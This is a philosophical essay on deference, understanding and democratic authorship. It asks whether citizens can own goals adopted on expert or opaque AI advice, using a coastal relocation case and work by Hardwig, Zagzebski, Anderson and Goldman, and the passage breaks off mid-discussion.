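# Deference Without Understanding as a Basis for Legitimate Human Goal-Setting

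## The question: can people set a goal they do not understand?

In philosophy, deference means adopting a belief or making a choice because someone else holds or recommends it, without understanding that person's reasons. Democracies depend on it. Voters support limits on chemicals they know nothing about, or a pension reform whose arithmetic they have never seen, because they trust toxicologists and actuaries. They usually regard the resulting policy as something their country decided. AI systems now supply some of the advice that used to come only from human experts, which makes an old question more important: if people adopt a goal on advice they cannot understand, is the goal theirs?

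### What the words mean

In goal-setting, a group chooses the ends that its institutions or AI systems should pursue. For example, a parliament sets a goal when it commits its country to net-zero emissions by a certain year, and the officials who draft the regulations look for ways to reach it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean" concept. Here, understanding, or comprehension, means grasping why a claim is true or why a policy would have its effects, rather than merely believing that it is so. Someone can know that a bridge will carry forty tonnes because an engineer told her, without understanding why it will. Some philosophers think that testimony in general can pass on knowledge directly but not understanding, because each person has to grasp the reasons herself. If they are right, and if setting a goal requires comprehension,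 good advice alone can never be enough to set one.

Authorship is the hardest term. People author a goal when it counts as their own decision rather than one somebody made for them. One objection is that no single voter decides anything. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, answer with an account of joint authorship. Suppose two people who share a house agree to paint it blue. Each intends that they paint it together, plans to do a part that fits with the other's, and will go ahead if the other does. When the house turns blue as a result, they are joint authors of its colour, although neither controlled the outcome alone. Lovett and Zuehl think citizens can be joint authors of what their state does in the same way.

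Lovett and Zuehl argue that citizens' approval of a policy is not enough to make it their own. The citizens' shared intentions have to cause the policy, in something like the normal way. They support this with a thought experiment in which a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws, and a country replaces its legislature with it. The laws improve, and everyone may be delighted with them. Yet the country seems to have lost something, and the loss can't be one of equality, since everyone equally lacks power over the laws. Philosophers who trace democracy's intrinsic value to equality alone can deny that there is a loss. Niko Kolodny, who holds a view of that kind, accepts that even a rigid constitution written by people long dead poses no essential threat to democratic values. But anyone who does see a loss has to concede that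 a policy may be excellent and welcome without being the people's own.

Legitimacy is a different property. A decision is legitimate when the state may rightly carry it out and enforce it, even on those who voted against it. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) ties this permission to the process that produced the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, calling a regime legitimate if its participants believe in it. A survey could measure that belief, but not whether the state is morally entitled to act.

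A decision can be legitimate even if the people it binds did not author it. Estlund takes the jury trial as his model of a legitimate procedure. After a properly run trial, the jailer has a duty to hold the convict, within limits, even if the jury made a mistake, and nobody would call the convict an author of the verdict. So doubts about authorship are not automatically doubts about legitimacy, though they may lead to them. Lovett (2020) points out in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* that many philosophers think coercion is easier to justify when the laws manifest the autonomous will of the people they coerce.

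### Believing an adviser and owning a decision

When people consult an adviser who knows far more than they do, we can ask whether it is rational for them to believe the adviser. We can also ask whether a decision based on that belief is their own. People often answer the first question and assume they have also answered the second.

Estlund calls one version of this mistake the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his example, it makes good sense to defer to a doctor about a disease, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who is right that a tumour should be removed, but removes it without asking, takes the decision away from the patient. If the patient had consented, the decision would have been hers, even if she understood no more about oncology.

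This makes medicine an attractive model for anyone who thinks people can own decisions they don't understand. But the model is limited because, as Estlund stresses, most people have never consented to their government's political authority. If a public policy is the citizens' own, it must be because of how they take part in the decision and can undo it, not because each of them consented as a patient does.

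A decision can also be people's own when they had no good reason for the belief behind it, though this is less clear. If a country moves its capital on an astrologer's word, its people had no good reason to believe him, but the blunder still seems to be theirs. Lovett would agree only in part. In one of Lovett's examples, a graduate chooses banking over philosophy because of a horoscope, and banking happens to be the better career for her. Lovett thinks this lucky true belief puts her in no better position to choose autonomously than having no opinion. If that is right, rational belief is part of authorship, but the case of the uninvited surgeon shows that it isn't all of it.

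### The coast

In an invented case, a country with a long, low coast must choose between building sea walls and moving its coastal towns inland over fifty years. According to the official forecast, the walls would hold for a few decades, after which storms would overtop them more and more often. By then, the country would have spent more on walls than the move would cost. After months of campaigning, a clear majority votes in a referendum to move the towns. Hardly any of these voters could explain why the walls would fail; they believe it because they trust the source of the forecast. Moving the towns then becomes the government's goal, and ministries work and budget for it.

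In version A, a panel of hydrologists and economists makes the forecast and publishes its data and models. Ordinary voters can't follow them, but other hydrologists can, and the panel's members can answer questions before a parliamentary committee.

In version B, the forecast comes from an AI system with a good record on shorter-range forecasts. Nobody, including the engineers who built it, can retrace how the system got from the data to the forecast. Everything else is the same as in version A, including the content of the forecast, the campaign, the vote, and a later parliament's right to change course.

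Neither forecast settles the choice by itself, because voters also have to weigh what an old harbour town is worth to the people who live there and how much today's taxpayers owe to people not yet born. But few people would vote to leave if the walls would stand for three hundred years. So the voters defer on a point that largely decides the outcome, though their own values still affect how they vote. Version B also differs from the deity's algorithm in an important respect, because the AI system makes no law and the citizens can vote against its forecast. It is less clear how much that difference matters if they never do.

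Version B is close to current practice. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began to use an AI model from Google DeepMind in its official forecasts. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) quotes the hurricane expert Michael Lowry on how it works: "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." According to Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026), the model predicted five days ahead, with 80% confidence, that Hurricane Melissa would make landfall in Jamaica at Category 5, the highest strength, and the Center's staff had by then spent months checking the model's performance. Human forecasters still blend several models and make the final call, and they can check a hurricane forecast within days, but not a fifty-year forecast for a coastline. Some proposals go well beyond forecasting. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes letting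 AI systems make strategic decisions while humans keep control of long-run choices about values.

### The argument for authorship without comprehension

The case for treating version B like version A has three premises.

1. Citizens who back policies because they trust experts they cannot follow are still the authors of those policies.
2. What makes them authors is warranted trust together with control, not comprehension.
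3. People can have warranted trust in an AI system's forecasts, and control over what they do with them, in the same way.

Conclusion: people can be the authors of goals that they adopt on AI advice they do not understand.

In these premises, "trust" has the broad, everyday sense in which people trust bridges as well as doctors. Trust is warranted when people have good reason to think the source is reliable on the question at hand, even if they can't assess its claims directly. Control means that the people can refuse the advice, press objections to it, reverse the policy later and dismiss the officials who carry it out. The conclusion is only about what is possible, so it can be true even if many AI systems deserve no trust and some governments give their citizens no control.

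Premises 2 and 3 are enough to yield the conclusion. Premise 1 serves as evidence for premise 2. Most people feel sure that version A is an ordinary democratic decision, and premise 2 is supposed to be the best explanation of why it is one. Anderson (2011) gives premise 1 some support, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that technical policies keep their democratic legitimacy provided citizens can reliably judge which experts to trust. But getting from her claim to premise 1 takes a further step, because her claim is about legitimacy, and the convict and the jury illustrate that a legitimate decision need not be authored by the people it binds.

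Even someone who finds premise 1 obvious could dispute premise 2. Version A has several features that could each explain why the decision belongs to the voters. Premise 2 relies on two of them, that the voters have good reason to trust the panel and that they can reverse the policy. But somebody in the country also understands the forecast, and the panel's members can answer for their mistakes. These features mostly occur together in ordinary politics, so ordinary cases can't show which of them matters. In version B, nobody understands the forecast, and the forecaster itself, at least, can't answer for its mistakes. These differences make version B a useful test, but they also mean that intuitions about version A don't automatically carry over to it.

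### Two ways to resist it

One can reject premise 1 and hold that people always had to understand a policy to be its authors, and that current practice falls short of this. On this view, the voters in version A approved a policy and caused it, but did not understand what they were doing in the way authors must, and version B only makes an existing failure easier to see. A serious drawback of this position is that much ordinary legislation, on drug safety or bank capital for instance, would not be the people's own, or only to a small degree.

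Lovett comes close to accepting that consequence. He imagines a democracy whose citizens know nothing about politics and follow their elites completely, while the elites are benevolent technocrats who always enact the best policies. He thinks this democracy lacks something valuable and would be better if its citizens were more informed and more independent. He also thinks that real citizens' shortcomings seriously impair their ability to rule themselves. But his condition is a matter of degree, and it requires knowledge of the relevant outcomes of one's choices. A voter on the coast could know that the walls will fail and roughly what the move will cost without understanding the hydrology. So Lovett's argument is a stronger objection to ignorant voters than to deferential ones, and a defender of premise 1 can accept much of it. To refute the premise, a critic has to show that authors need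 to understand why their choices lead to those outcomes, as well as what the outcomes are.

The other way to resist the argument is to grant that the voters in version A are authors but deny that the precedent extends to AI. A critic can reject premise 2 and say that deference works only where somebody understands the matter or can answer for the advice. Or the critic can accept premise 2 but reject premise 3, arguing that nobody can have warranted trust in a forecast that nobody can retrace, or keep real control over a policy based on such a forecast.

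This position is easier to accept, since it leaves ordinary democratic politics as it is. But the voters in version A can't retrace the panel's reasoning any more than the voters in version B can retrace the system's, so defenders of this position must explain why it matters to the voters' own authorship that some hydrologist could. The reason may be that the hydrologists' ability to check each other gives the voters good reason to trust the panel. But then a long enough record of accurate forecasts might give them equally good reason to trust the AI system. Or the reason may be that a decision is only the people's own if they can demand reasons from someone and hold that person responsible for them, in which case no record of accuracy would be long enough.

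## When it is rational to believe an expert without understanding the reasons

If warranted trust is part of what makes a policy the voters' own, voters must be able to have good reason to believe what they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the best-known account of how this is possible. It starts from a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

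### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig considers two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has evidence for p, meaning roughly any facts or arguments that count towards establishing that p is true. B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig thinks this is enough to give B good reasons to believe p as well.

In version A of the coast case, p could be the claim that storms will overtop the sea walls within a few decades, with the panel as A and a voter as B. The voter knows that the panel's members have studied coasts for years and have modelled this one. That is a good reason to think they have evidence about the walls, though it isn't itself a fact about waves or concrete.

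Hardwig makes B's position as weak as he can. B has not done the inquiry that would produce the evidence, is not competent to do it, and may lack the talent ever to become competent. B also cannot assess the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand what it is or how it supports p. Hardwig is in this position himself with relativity, because he tried and failed to learn first-year calculus and can't read the books that support his belief. He still concludes that B's belief is rational.

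His main argument is that the alternative is absurd. In any complex society, people collectively know far more about most subjects than one person could learn. If it were irrational to believe something without having the evidence, most of their beliefs would be irrational, and each person would become less rational as the society learned more.

This shows that lacking the evidence does not by itself make a belief irrational. But a particular case of deference is rational only if B has good reasons to think that A knows the subject. Hardwig admits that laypeople can catch only the more obvious quacks on their own. Mostly they have to ask other experts, as a patient asks several doctors which cardiologist to see. In this longer version of the formula, B has good reasons to trust another expert, C, who has good reasons to think that A's belief in p is well founded. B has chosen more carefully,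 but still depends on experts. Hardwig's argument doesn't settle how well laypeople make such choices, which is partly an empirical question.

Hardwig accepts that a person can study a few questions of her choosing until she can judge them for herself. If she tried to do this for every question, as responsibility might seem to require, he thinks she would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs, because her casual inquiries would replace other people's sustained ones. Even a second-rate expert would usually do better. Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert judge whether they are any good, and that she sometimes has to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

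He allows exceptions. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree among themselves, she should suspend judgment or admit that she is picking a side on some basis other than reason. These exceptions probably come up more often in politics than in physics, since experts on public questions tend to have employers and allegiances. They give the layperson grounds to distrust an expert, but they don't make her competent to judge the expert's subject.

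### Where the chain has to end

Deference can run through a long chain of people. A voter may believe a newspaper that relied on a minister, who relied on an adviser, who had read the panel's report. For the chain to be sound, Hardwig writes, "it must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". His reason is that nobody can establish a claim merely by finding out who believes it. If the adviser had got his view from the newspaper instead, their agreement would be no reason to think the walls will fail.

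The requirement applies to the chain, so B doesn't have to hold the evidence or know who does. Hardwig even grants that B can have good reasons to believe p when A turns out to have none, for example because A is a skilful fraud. B's belief is then rational even though the chain doesn't end in evidence for p.

No one person has to hold all of the evidence. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then analysed more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the report. Hardwig says that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does. In both cases,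 the trust ultimately rests on people who have the evidence for some part of the result.

Evidence about A's reliability can't meet the requirement. B may have excellent evidence that A is usually right, but according to Hardwig this only helps to show that A knows what she is talking about. Learning of A's evidence doesn't make the case for p any stronger. One could object that an expert's word is evidence, since it makes p more probable for B. Hardwig answers that most of his argument survives if the objector grants that B's reasons depend on A's.

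That seems right, and the dependence is what matters for version B. Voters can learn something about the AI system from its good record. The engineers have the data that went into the forecast, but they can't say how the data support it. So the chain is unsound by Hardwig's standard, however good the record is, unless the system itself can be the "someone" who possesses the evidence. His standard may be too strict, though.

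In a second paper (1991), Hardwig argued that much of our knowledge rests on the trustworthiness of people. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements without repeating them relies on the colleague's honesty and care as well as her skill. If she invented the numbers, his result is unreliable even if his own work is good. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) discusses both papers and proposes how believing on trust can ground knowledge.

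### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

So far B has had no reasons of her own that bear on p. Suppose a fisherman in one of the coastal towns has watched the old harbour wall survive forty winters, and thinks that new walls would hold. Then he hears the panel's forecast. How much weight, if any, should he still give to what he has seen?

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends pre-emption, the view that an authority's belief that p is a reason to believe p that replaces one's other reasons instead of adding to them. The fisherman would still remember the forty winters, but he would stop using them to decide what to believe about the walls. She thinks he should defer to the panel in this way if he judges, after honest reflection, that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working the matter out himself. This condition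 does not include Hardwig's requirement that someone possess the evidence. Zagzebski accepts that even a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for its user, although she thinks that trust between people makes for a stronger kind of authority.

Her argument for pre-emption, which she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns track records. Suppose the fisherman gives the panel's opinion extra weight but still sometimes follows his own judgment instead. He is right as often as the panel when he agrees with it, but whenhe goes against it, he is relying on the less reliable judgment. So over many questions he does best by always following the panel.

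The main rival to pre-emption is the total-evidence view, on which one should treat the expert's word as a strong reason and combine it with one's other reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy among its defenders. They differ over how far to allow pre-emption. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, accepts that it can be appropriate when a clueless layperson faces an authority known to be highly reliable. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, opposes any general policy, including always replacing one's reasons with the expert's word and always adding the expert's word to them.

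### A worked example

An expert and a layperson both answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Before either speaks, yes and no are equally likely. The expert is right 90% of the time and the layperson 60%. Their errors are independent, so the expert's being wrong on a question makes it neither more nor less likely that the layperson is wrong too. In 100 questions, we should expect these results:

| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
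|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 54 | 36 |
| Expert wrong | 6 | 4 |

The expert and the layperson agree on 58 of 100 questions, and their shared answer is right on 54 of those (about 93%). They disagree on the other 42, and the expert is right on 36 (about 86%). So a layperson who weighs the two opinions properly will side with the expert every time. Her own opinion only moves her confidence slightly above or below the 90% she would have on the expert's word alone.

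Suppose she instead follows her own view on a random fifth of the questions and defers on the rest. She is then right 60% of the time on that fifth and 90% of the time on the others, or 84% overall. The track-record argument is correct that she would be right more often if she always deferred.

But it isn't an objection to weighing as such, because proper weighing gives the same answers as pre-emption and so the same 90% accuracy. Weighing also adjusts her confidence according to whether she and the expert agree, which sometimes affects what she should do. Someone who would sign an irreversible contract only if she were at least 88% sure should sign when she and the expert agree and hold off when they don't. If she pre-empts, she will be 90% sure each time and always sign.

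Arnon Keren, who accepts pre-emption but not the track-record argument for it, points out that a layperson can also suspend judgment. Suspending judgment on all 42 disagreements in the example would prevent 6 false beliefs but also 36 true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true belief is good. Zagzebski concedes that people who hate falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. She adds that experts can withhold judgment too, and a layperson can follow them in that.

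A better practical argument for pre-emption is that it protects a layperson who overestimates her own reliability. She can weigh her opinion against an expert's properly only if she knows roughly how reliable her own is. If she is right 60% of the time but thinks it is 95%, she will overrule an expert who is right 90% of the time whenever they disagree, and her accuracy will be 60% instead of the 90% she would get by deferring. Hardwig's layperson, who can't assess the evidence, is badly placed to notice this error.

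### When the layperson knows something

In the example, the layperson has only a weak opinion. The expert's answer shifts the odds by nine to one, so a reason that favours the opposite answer more strongly than that should outweigh it. Laypeople occasionally have such a reason. Jäger discusses an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet surely shouldn't set aside what she sees.

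Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, reply that the astronomer is no authority on this question because looking at the sky is at least as good a method as hers. Jäger finds this odd, since it would mean that the astronomer also loses her authority when the layperson looks up and sees the comet just as predicted. Zagzebski treats a similar case more naturally. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. But the patient has then used his own beliefs about pills to judge the doctor, and if pre-emption allows this, it is much closer to weighing than it first appears.

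Another objection is that pre-emption wastes good reasons. Dormandy argues that an expert's belief together with an independent reason of one's own often supports a conclusion better than the expert's belief alone, as in the example's rise from 90% to 93%. Pre-emptionists answer that the layperson may be counting the same reason twice. If the panel has already used the harbour's storm records, its forecast already reflects the fisherman's forty winters, and he shouldn't lower his confidence in it because of them. Jäger objects that learning that an expert relies on one's own reason gives one a new, distinct reason. Even if it does, that reason needn't add support. If the expert's answer already takes full account of what the layperson knows, the layperson's confidence should stay at 90%.

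Lackey's best-known objection concerns people who grow up in irrational communities. Someone raised among white supremacists may honestly judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and if she pre-empts, she sets aside the reasons that might have led her to doubt them. Jäger replies that this is a problem only if an authority is whoever the believer takes to be one. If authorities must really be better informed, these leaders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help someone who has picked the wrong leaders. Weighing the leaders' views against her other beliefs may not help her much either, since most of those beliefs come from the same community.

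For a coastal voter with no special knowledge, then, the two views give nearly the same advice, which is to believe the forecast.

### What thinking for oneself adds

Even if the voter should believe the forecast, she might gain something by trying to follow the reasoning. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, imagines a student who believes a rule of logic because her professor and textbook tell her it is valid. After more work, she sees why it is valid. She already knew that it was, but she has now gained understanding, which Matheson thinks nobody can get by deference alone.

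She is also better prepared for new evidence. In another of Matheson's examples, a man believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. He then hears that a certain set of studies was badly flawed, but he doesn't know whether his source relied on them, so he can't tell whether to change his mind. A coastal voter would be in the same position if she read that a widely used storm database contained errors. This affects control as well as belief, because people who can reverse a policy still need to know when the reasons for it no longer hold. If they can't work this out themselves, somebody has to tell them, as other hydrologists could in version A.

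Matheson thinks trying to understand the experts' reasons can help even when the attempt fails. Someone who reads the climate literature and can't follow the statistics may still learn what the debate is about and where his own limits lie. This counts only against *mere* deference, where a person takes the expert's word and never looks at the reasons. The student can believe her professor and also try to see why the rule holds. But Matheson thinks she isn't justified in believing her own conclusion if it conflicts with an expert consensus.

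Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, doubts that understanding requires independent judgment. A student can learn from a teacher how the parts of an epidemic model fit together, and how to derive the rate of spread from them, without assessing whether the teacher is right. If Dellsén is correct, voters could learn why the walls would fail, given the panel's model, while still relying on the panel's word that the model is true.

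Dellsén's own argument for thinking for oneself applies to experts, whose independence benefits everyone else. Suppose three experts, each right 90% of the time, all answer yes to a question on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If each reached her answer independently, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as for one expert. Dellsén likewise argues that if thousands of climate scientists had merely accepted the word of a small, powerful group, their 97% agreement that humans are warming the planet would be no better evidence than that group's opinion. Laypeople can rely on the consensus because the scientists have largely made up their own minds. The voters in version A therefore have a reason to care that outside hydrologists can follow the panel's work, even though the voters can't follow it themselves. If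 those hydrologists check the forecast and agree with it, the voters have better grounds for believing it.

### From rational belief to a decision of one's own

Zagzebski argues that believing on authority is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it, since a person who governs her own beliefs well will see that others are often better placed to find the truth. Hardwig, however, ends by saying that our dependence on experts threatens individual autonomy and responsibility, as well as equality and democracy, and he leaves that problem for another occasion.

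A small change to the coast case shows that the problem is real. Suppose the panel has the legal power to relocate towns, makes the same forecast and orders the move without a referendum. The residents have as much reason to believe the forecast as the voters in version A had, but they didn't decide to move, just as the uninvited surgeon's patient didn't decide to have the operation.

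## How laypeople judge experts, and how well voters do it

The voters in version A decided to move their towns, but they relied on the panel's word. By Hardwig's formula, that was rational only if they had good reason to think the panel knew its subject. Premise 1 is much less appealing if the same voters would have backed a forecast from frauds with impressive titles just as readily. So the premise needs an account of how well people without training can tell good experts from bad ones, which Hardwig didn't provide.

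### Judging the expert instead of the claim

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that laypeople can judge experts well enough for technical policy to stay democratically legitimate. She proposes that they use second-order assessment, which means judging whether a source deserves trust rather than judging its claims directly. She assumes only that citizens have a high-school education and can search the web, without access to scholarly work that isn't posted there.

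This citizen starts with expertise, meaning access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. For technical questions, Anderson ranks the people who might testify, from least to most expert:

1. laypeople
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in some distant applied science
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. scientists from another field who have a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the statistics
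5. scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish research in the field
7. scientists whose current work other experts in the field recognise and build on
8. leaders of the field, who developed its accepted theories or standard methods

Testimony should count for more the further down the list the speaker is, with the steepest increase over the last three levels. She thinks almost anyone can place a speaker on the list, because biographies and publication lists are online. She doesn't extend the ranking to value judgments, on which scientists have no special expertise.

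The citizen also has to judge whether an expert is honest, meaning that she says what she believes and doesn't mislead people by reporting only part of it. Warning signs include money from someone with a stake in the answer, past plagiarism or fakery, cherry-picked data, and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.

An expert can be well qualified and sincere and still ignore every opposing argument, so Anderson also has laypeople assess whether experts are epistemically responsible. Responsible experts answer to other people who know the subject. Experts evade that duty when they refuse to share data without good reason, avoid peer review, or go to the press before making their case to colleagues.

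Another sign is what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality, which is repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to it. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered. If he had wrongly objected that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, he would have given a reply, and Anderson says nobody could then fault him for dialogic irrationality.

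So laypeople can use the test to rule out speakers who don't respond. It helps them much less in deciding which of the others to believe, because a fluent denier with a false answer to everything would pass.

Laypeople need to know whether the trustworthy experts agree. They can look at reviews of the published research, properly conducted surveys of experts, and reports from bodies such as national academies of science. Anderson advises them to accept a consensus despite a handful of dissenters or a few cases of error, and to suspend judgment until there is one. That advice is awkward for voters, because a referendum may take place before the experts agree.

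### The climate case

Anderson tried out her criteria on global warming in April 2010. She used only what a citizen could find in the first few results of a simple web search or through prominent links from those results, mostly Wikipedia. This was enough to find out where scientists stood. In one review of the scientific literature, 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. Among researchers with at least 20 publications in climate science, 97% to 98% accepted it, as did 32 national academies.

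She also looked at the Oregon Petition, which campaigners cited as evidence of scientific dissent. Only 3,697 of its 31,072 signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science. One was an active researcher, and six said they would no longer sign.

The two sides also responded differently to accusations of error, and a reader who can't check the statistics can still see the difference. After critics attacked a 1998 reconstruction of past temperatures, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found mistakes but upheld the main result. One of the original scientists corrected the mistakes and published new work using better data. Opponents ignored the investigation and the corrections and kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper.

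So citizens could have got this right quite easily, but many didn't. In a Gallup poll in 2010, only 50% of Americans believed that most scientists thought global warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. Over the same period, the share who thought its seriousness was exaggerated rose from 30% to 48%. Anderson mentions a complaint that poor wording made such polls look too gloomy. In a survey by the political scientist Jon Krosnick that year, 74% agreed that the earth had been warming. But even in that survey, only 30% attributed warming to human activity, while 45% thought human and natural causes were equally responsible.

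Anderson concludes that Americans were able to judge climate scientists but often were not disposed to. She partly blames the news media. In one analysis, nearly 60% of articles on climate change in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about its existence or causes, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. She also blames political segregation. In 1998, just under half of Republicans and Democrats alike believed that warming was happening. By 2008, 76% of Democrats did, but only 41% of Republicans.

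Her most troubling evidence is an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues. They showed people supposed climate authors, each with a photograph and strong academic credentials, and varied what the authors said. When an author said the risk was high, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When an author with the same credentials said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

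Both groups judged the expert partly by his message. This is sometimes rational. Someone with good evidence that the risk is high has some reason to doubt an author who denies it, just as a patient may doubt a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills a day. But on Anderson's account, citizens should use their judgment of the expert to decide what to believe about the climate, and these participants may have used their beliefs about the climate to judge the expert. If so, some of those who trusted the right scientists did so because they liked the conclusion.

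Anderson thinks a more democratic culture could narrow the gap. She suggests, among other things, recruiting spokespeople from varied backgrounds and having citizens who disagree talk face to face. At one such event, Europolis, which gathered citizens from across the European Union, support for major emissions cuts rose substantially. She admits that her proposals are speculative, since psychologists know more about these biases than about how to overcome them.

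### Choosing between rival experts

A voter's task is harder when two qualified people contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice in this position who has no opinion of her own on the subject, or none she would rely on. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the two experts give
- the number of other experts who agree with each
- other experts' appraisals of them, including formal credentials
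- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

The novice can seldom assess the arguments directly, because most of the premises require specialist knowledge, but she can compare how the experts perform. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. The novice only has to follow who has replied to what, but Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can also seem quick and well prepared.

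Counting experts doesn't require understanding the subject either, but, as Dellsén argues, experts who merely copy each other add no support. Goldman also covers experts who follow each other only some of the time. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if Y was more likely to agree with X if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say the odds that the hypothesis is true are 9 to 1 after hearing from X. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether X was right or wrong, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X was right but only 40% when X was wrong, the odds double to 18 to 1. So the novice needs to know something about how the experts formed their views, as well as how many experts there are.

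In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the more widely held view is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. The principle does seem to have exceptions. If a thousand competent people compared several experts before choosing one to follow, their choice is some evidence that the expert is reliable, even if they have copied him ever since.

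Credentials and conflicts of interest are the easiest kinds of evidence for a novice to use. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can see why the sponsor matters without knowing any pharmacology. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder for a novice to detect, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert will share it.

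Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because a claim they can't judge at one time can be obvious to them later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a way of knowing that others lack. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they can also give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend.

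Track records help the coastal voters up to a point. They can find out whether the panel's members were right about past storms, though they can't wait forty years to see whether the walls fail. Often they won't know even how the members did on past storms, since novices only occasionally learn the track records of the experts in a dispute. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Whether it is as easy as Anderson thinks

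Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, considers several criticisms of Anderson's criteria and thinks most of them can be answered. The philosopher Johnny Brennan worries about distinguished academics who comment on subjects outside their field. But Anderson's ranking already puts them below the specialists, and anyone who finds that too generous can leave them out. Brennan also argues that a novice must know the state of the science before she can tell whether a dissenter has answered his critics. Bennett replies that a novice can read enough to improve her judgment.

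That reply works better for some disputes than for others. A little reading shows that the fossil denier merely repeated himself. But when both sides give long technical answers, a novice may read for a few evenings and learn only that she can't tell who is right. Bennett concedes that most novices can't be expected to consult statistical reviews of the literature, as Anderson suggests they do. He also accepts the political theorist Melissa Lane's point that credentials help when scientists face cranks but not when eminent people in different disciplines disagree, for instance over whether schools should stay open in a pandemic.

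A similar dispute arose in Ghana in 2015, after the Food and Drugs Authority, the national regulator, approved trials of Ebola vaccines. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include some of the country's leading scientists, objected that one of the trials was unsafe. Many people heard about the dispute on the radio, amid rumours that the trials would spread the disease. Anderson's ranking of individuals is of little use when two institutions disagree, and without a consensus her advice would be to suspend judgment. Parliament did much the same by suspending the trials. It approved them five months later, but they had lost momentum and never took place, so the suspension had the same result as a rejection.

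Anderson discusses an objection from the philosopher Michael Fuerstein, who points out that an ordinary web search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. She answers that economists do agree on an important point, which is that tax cuts from the US rates of the time wouldn't produce enough growth to pay for themselves. She regards the lack of accessible sources on this as a democratic deficit that knowledgeable citizens ought to repair. Her reply seems fair, but it relies on people other than the voter to do part of the job. The exchange also suggests that climate change was an unusually easy test, since dozens of scientific bodies had already published consensus statements.

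### Believing experts and following them

Bennett objects that Anderson's criteria cover only half of what governments ask of citizens. He separates epistemic trust, which is believing something because a person says it is so, from recommendation trust, which is believing that one should do something because a person recommends it. Someone can reasonably have epistemic trust in an expert without recommendation trust.

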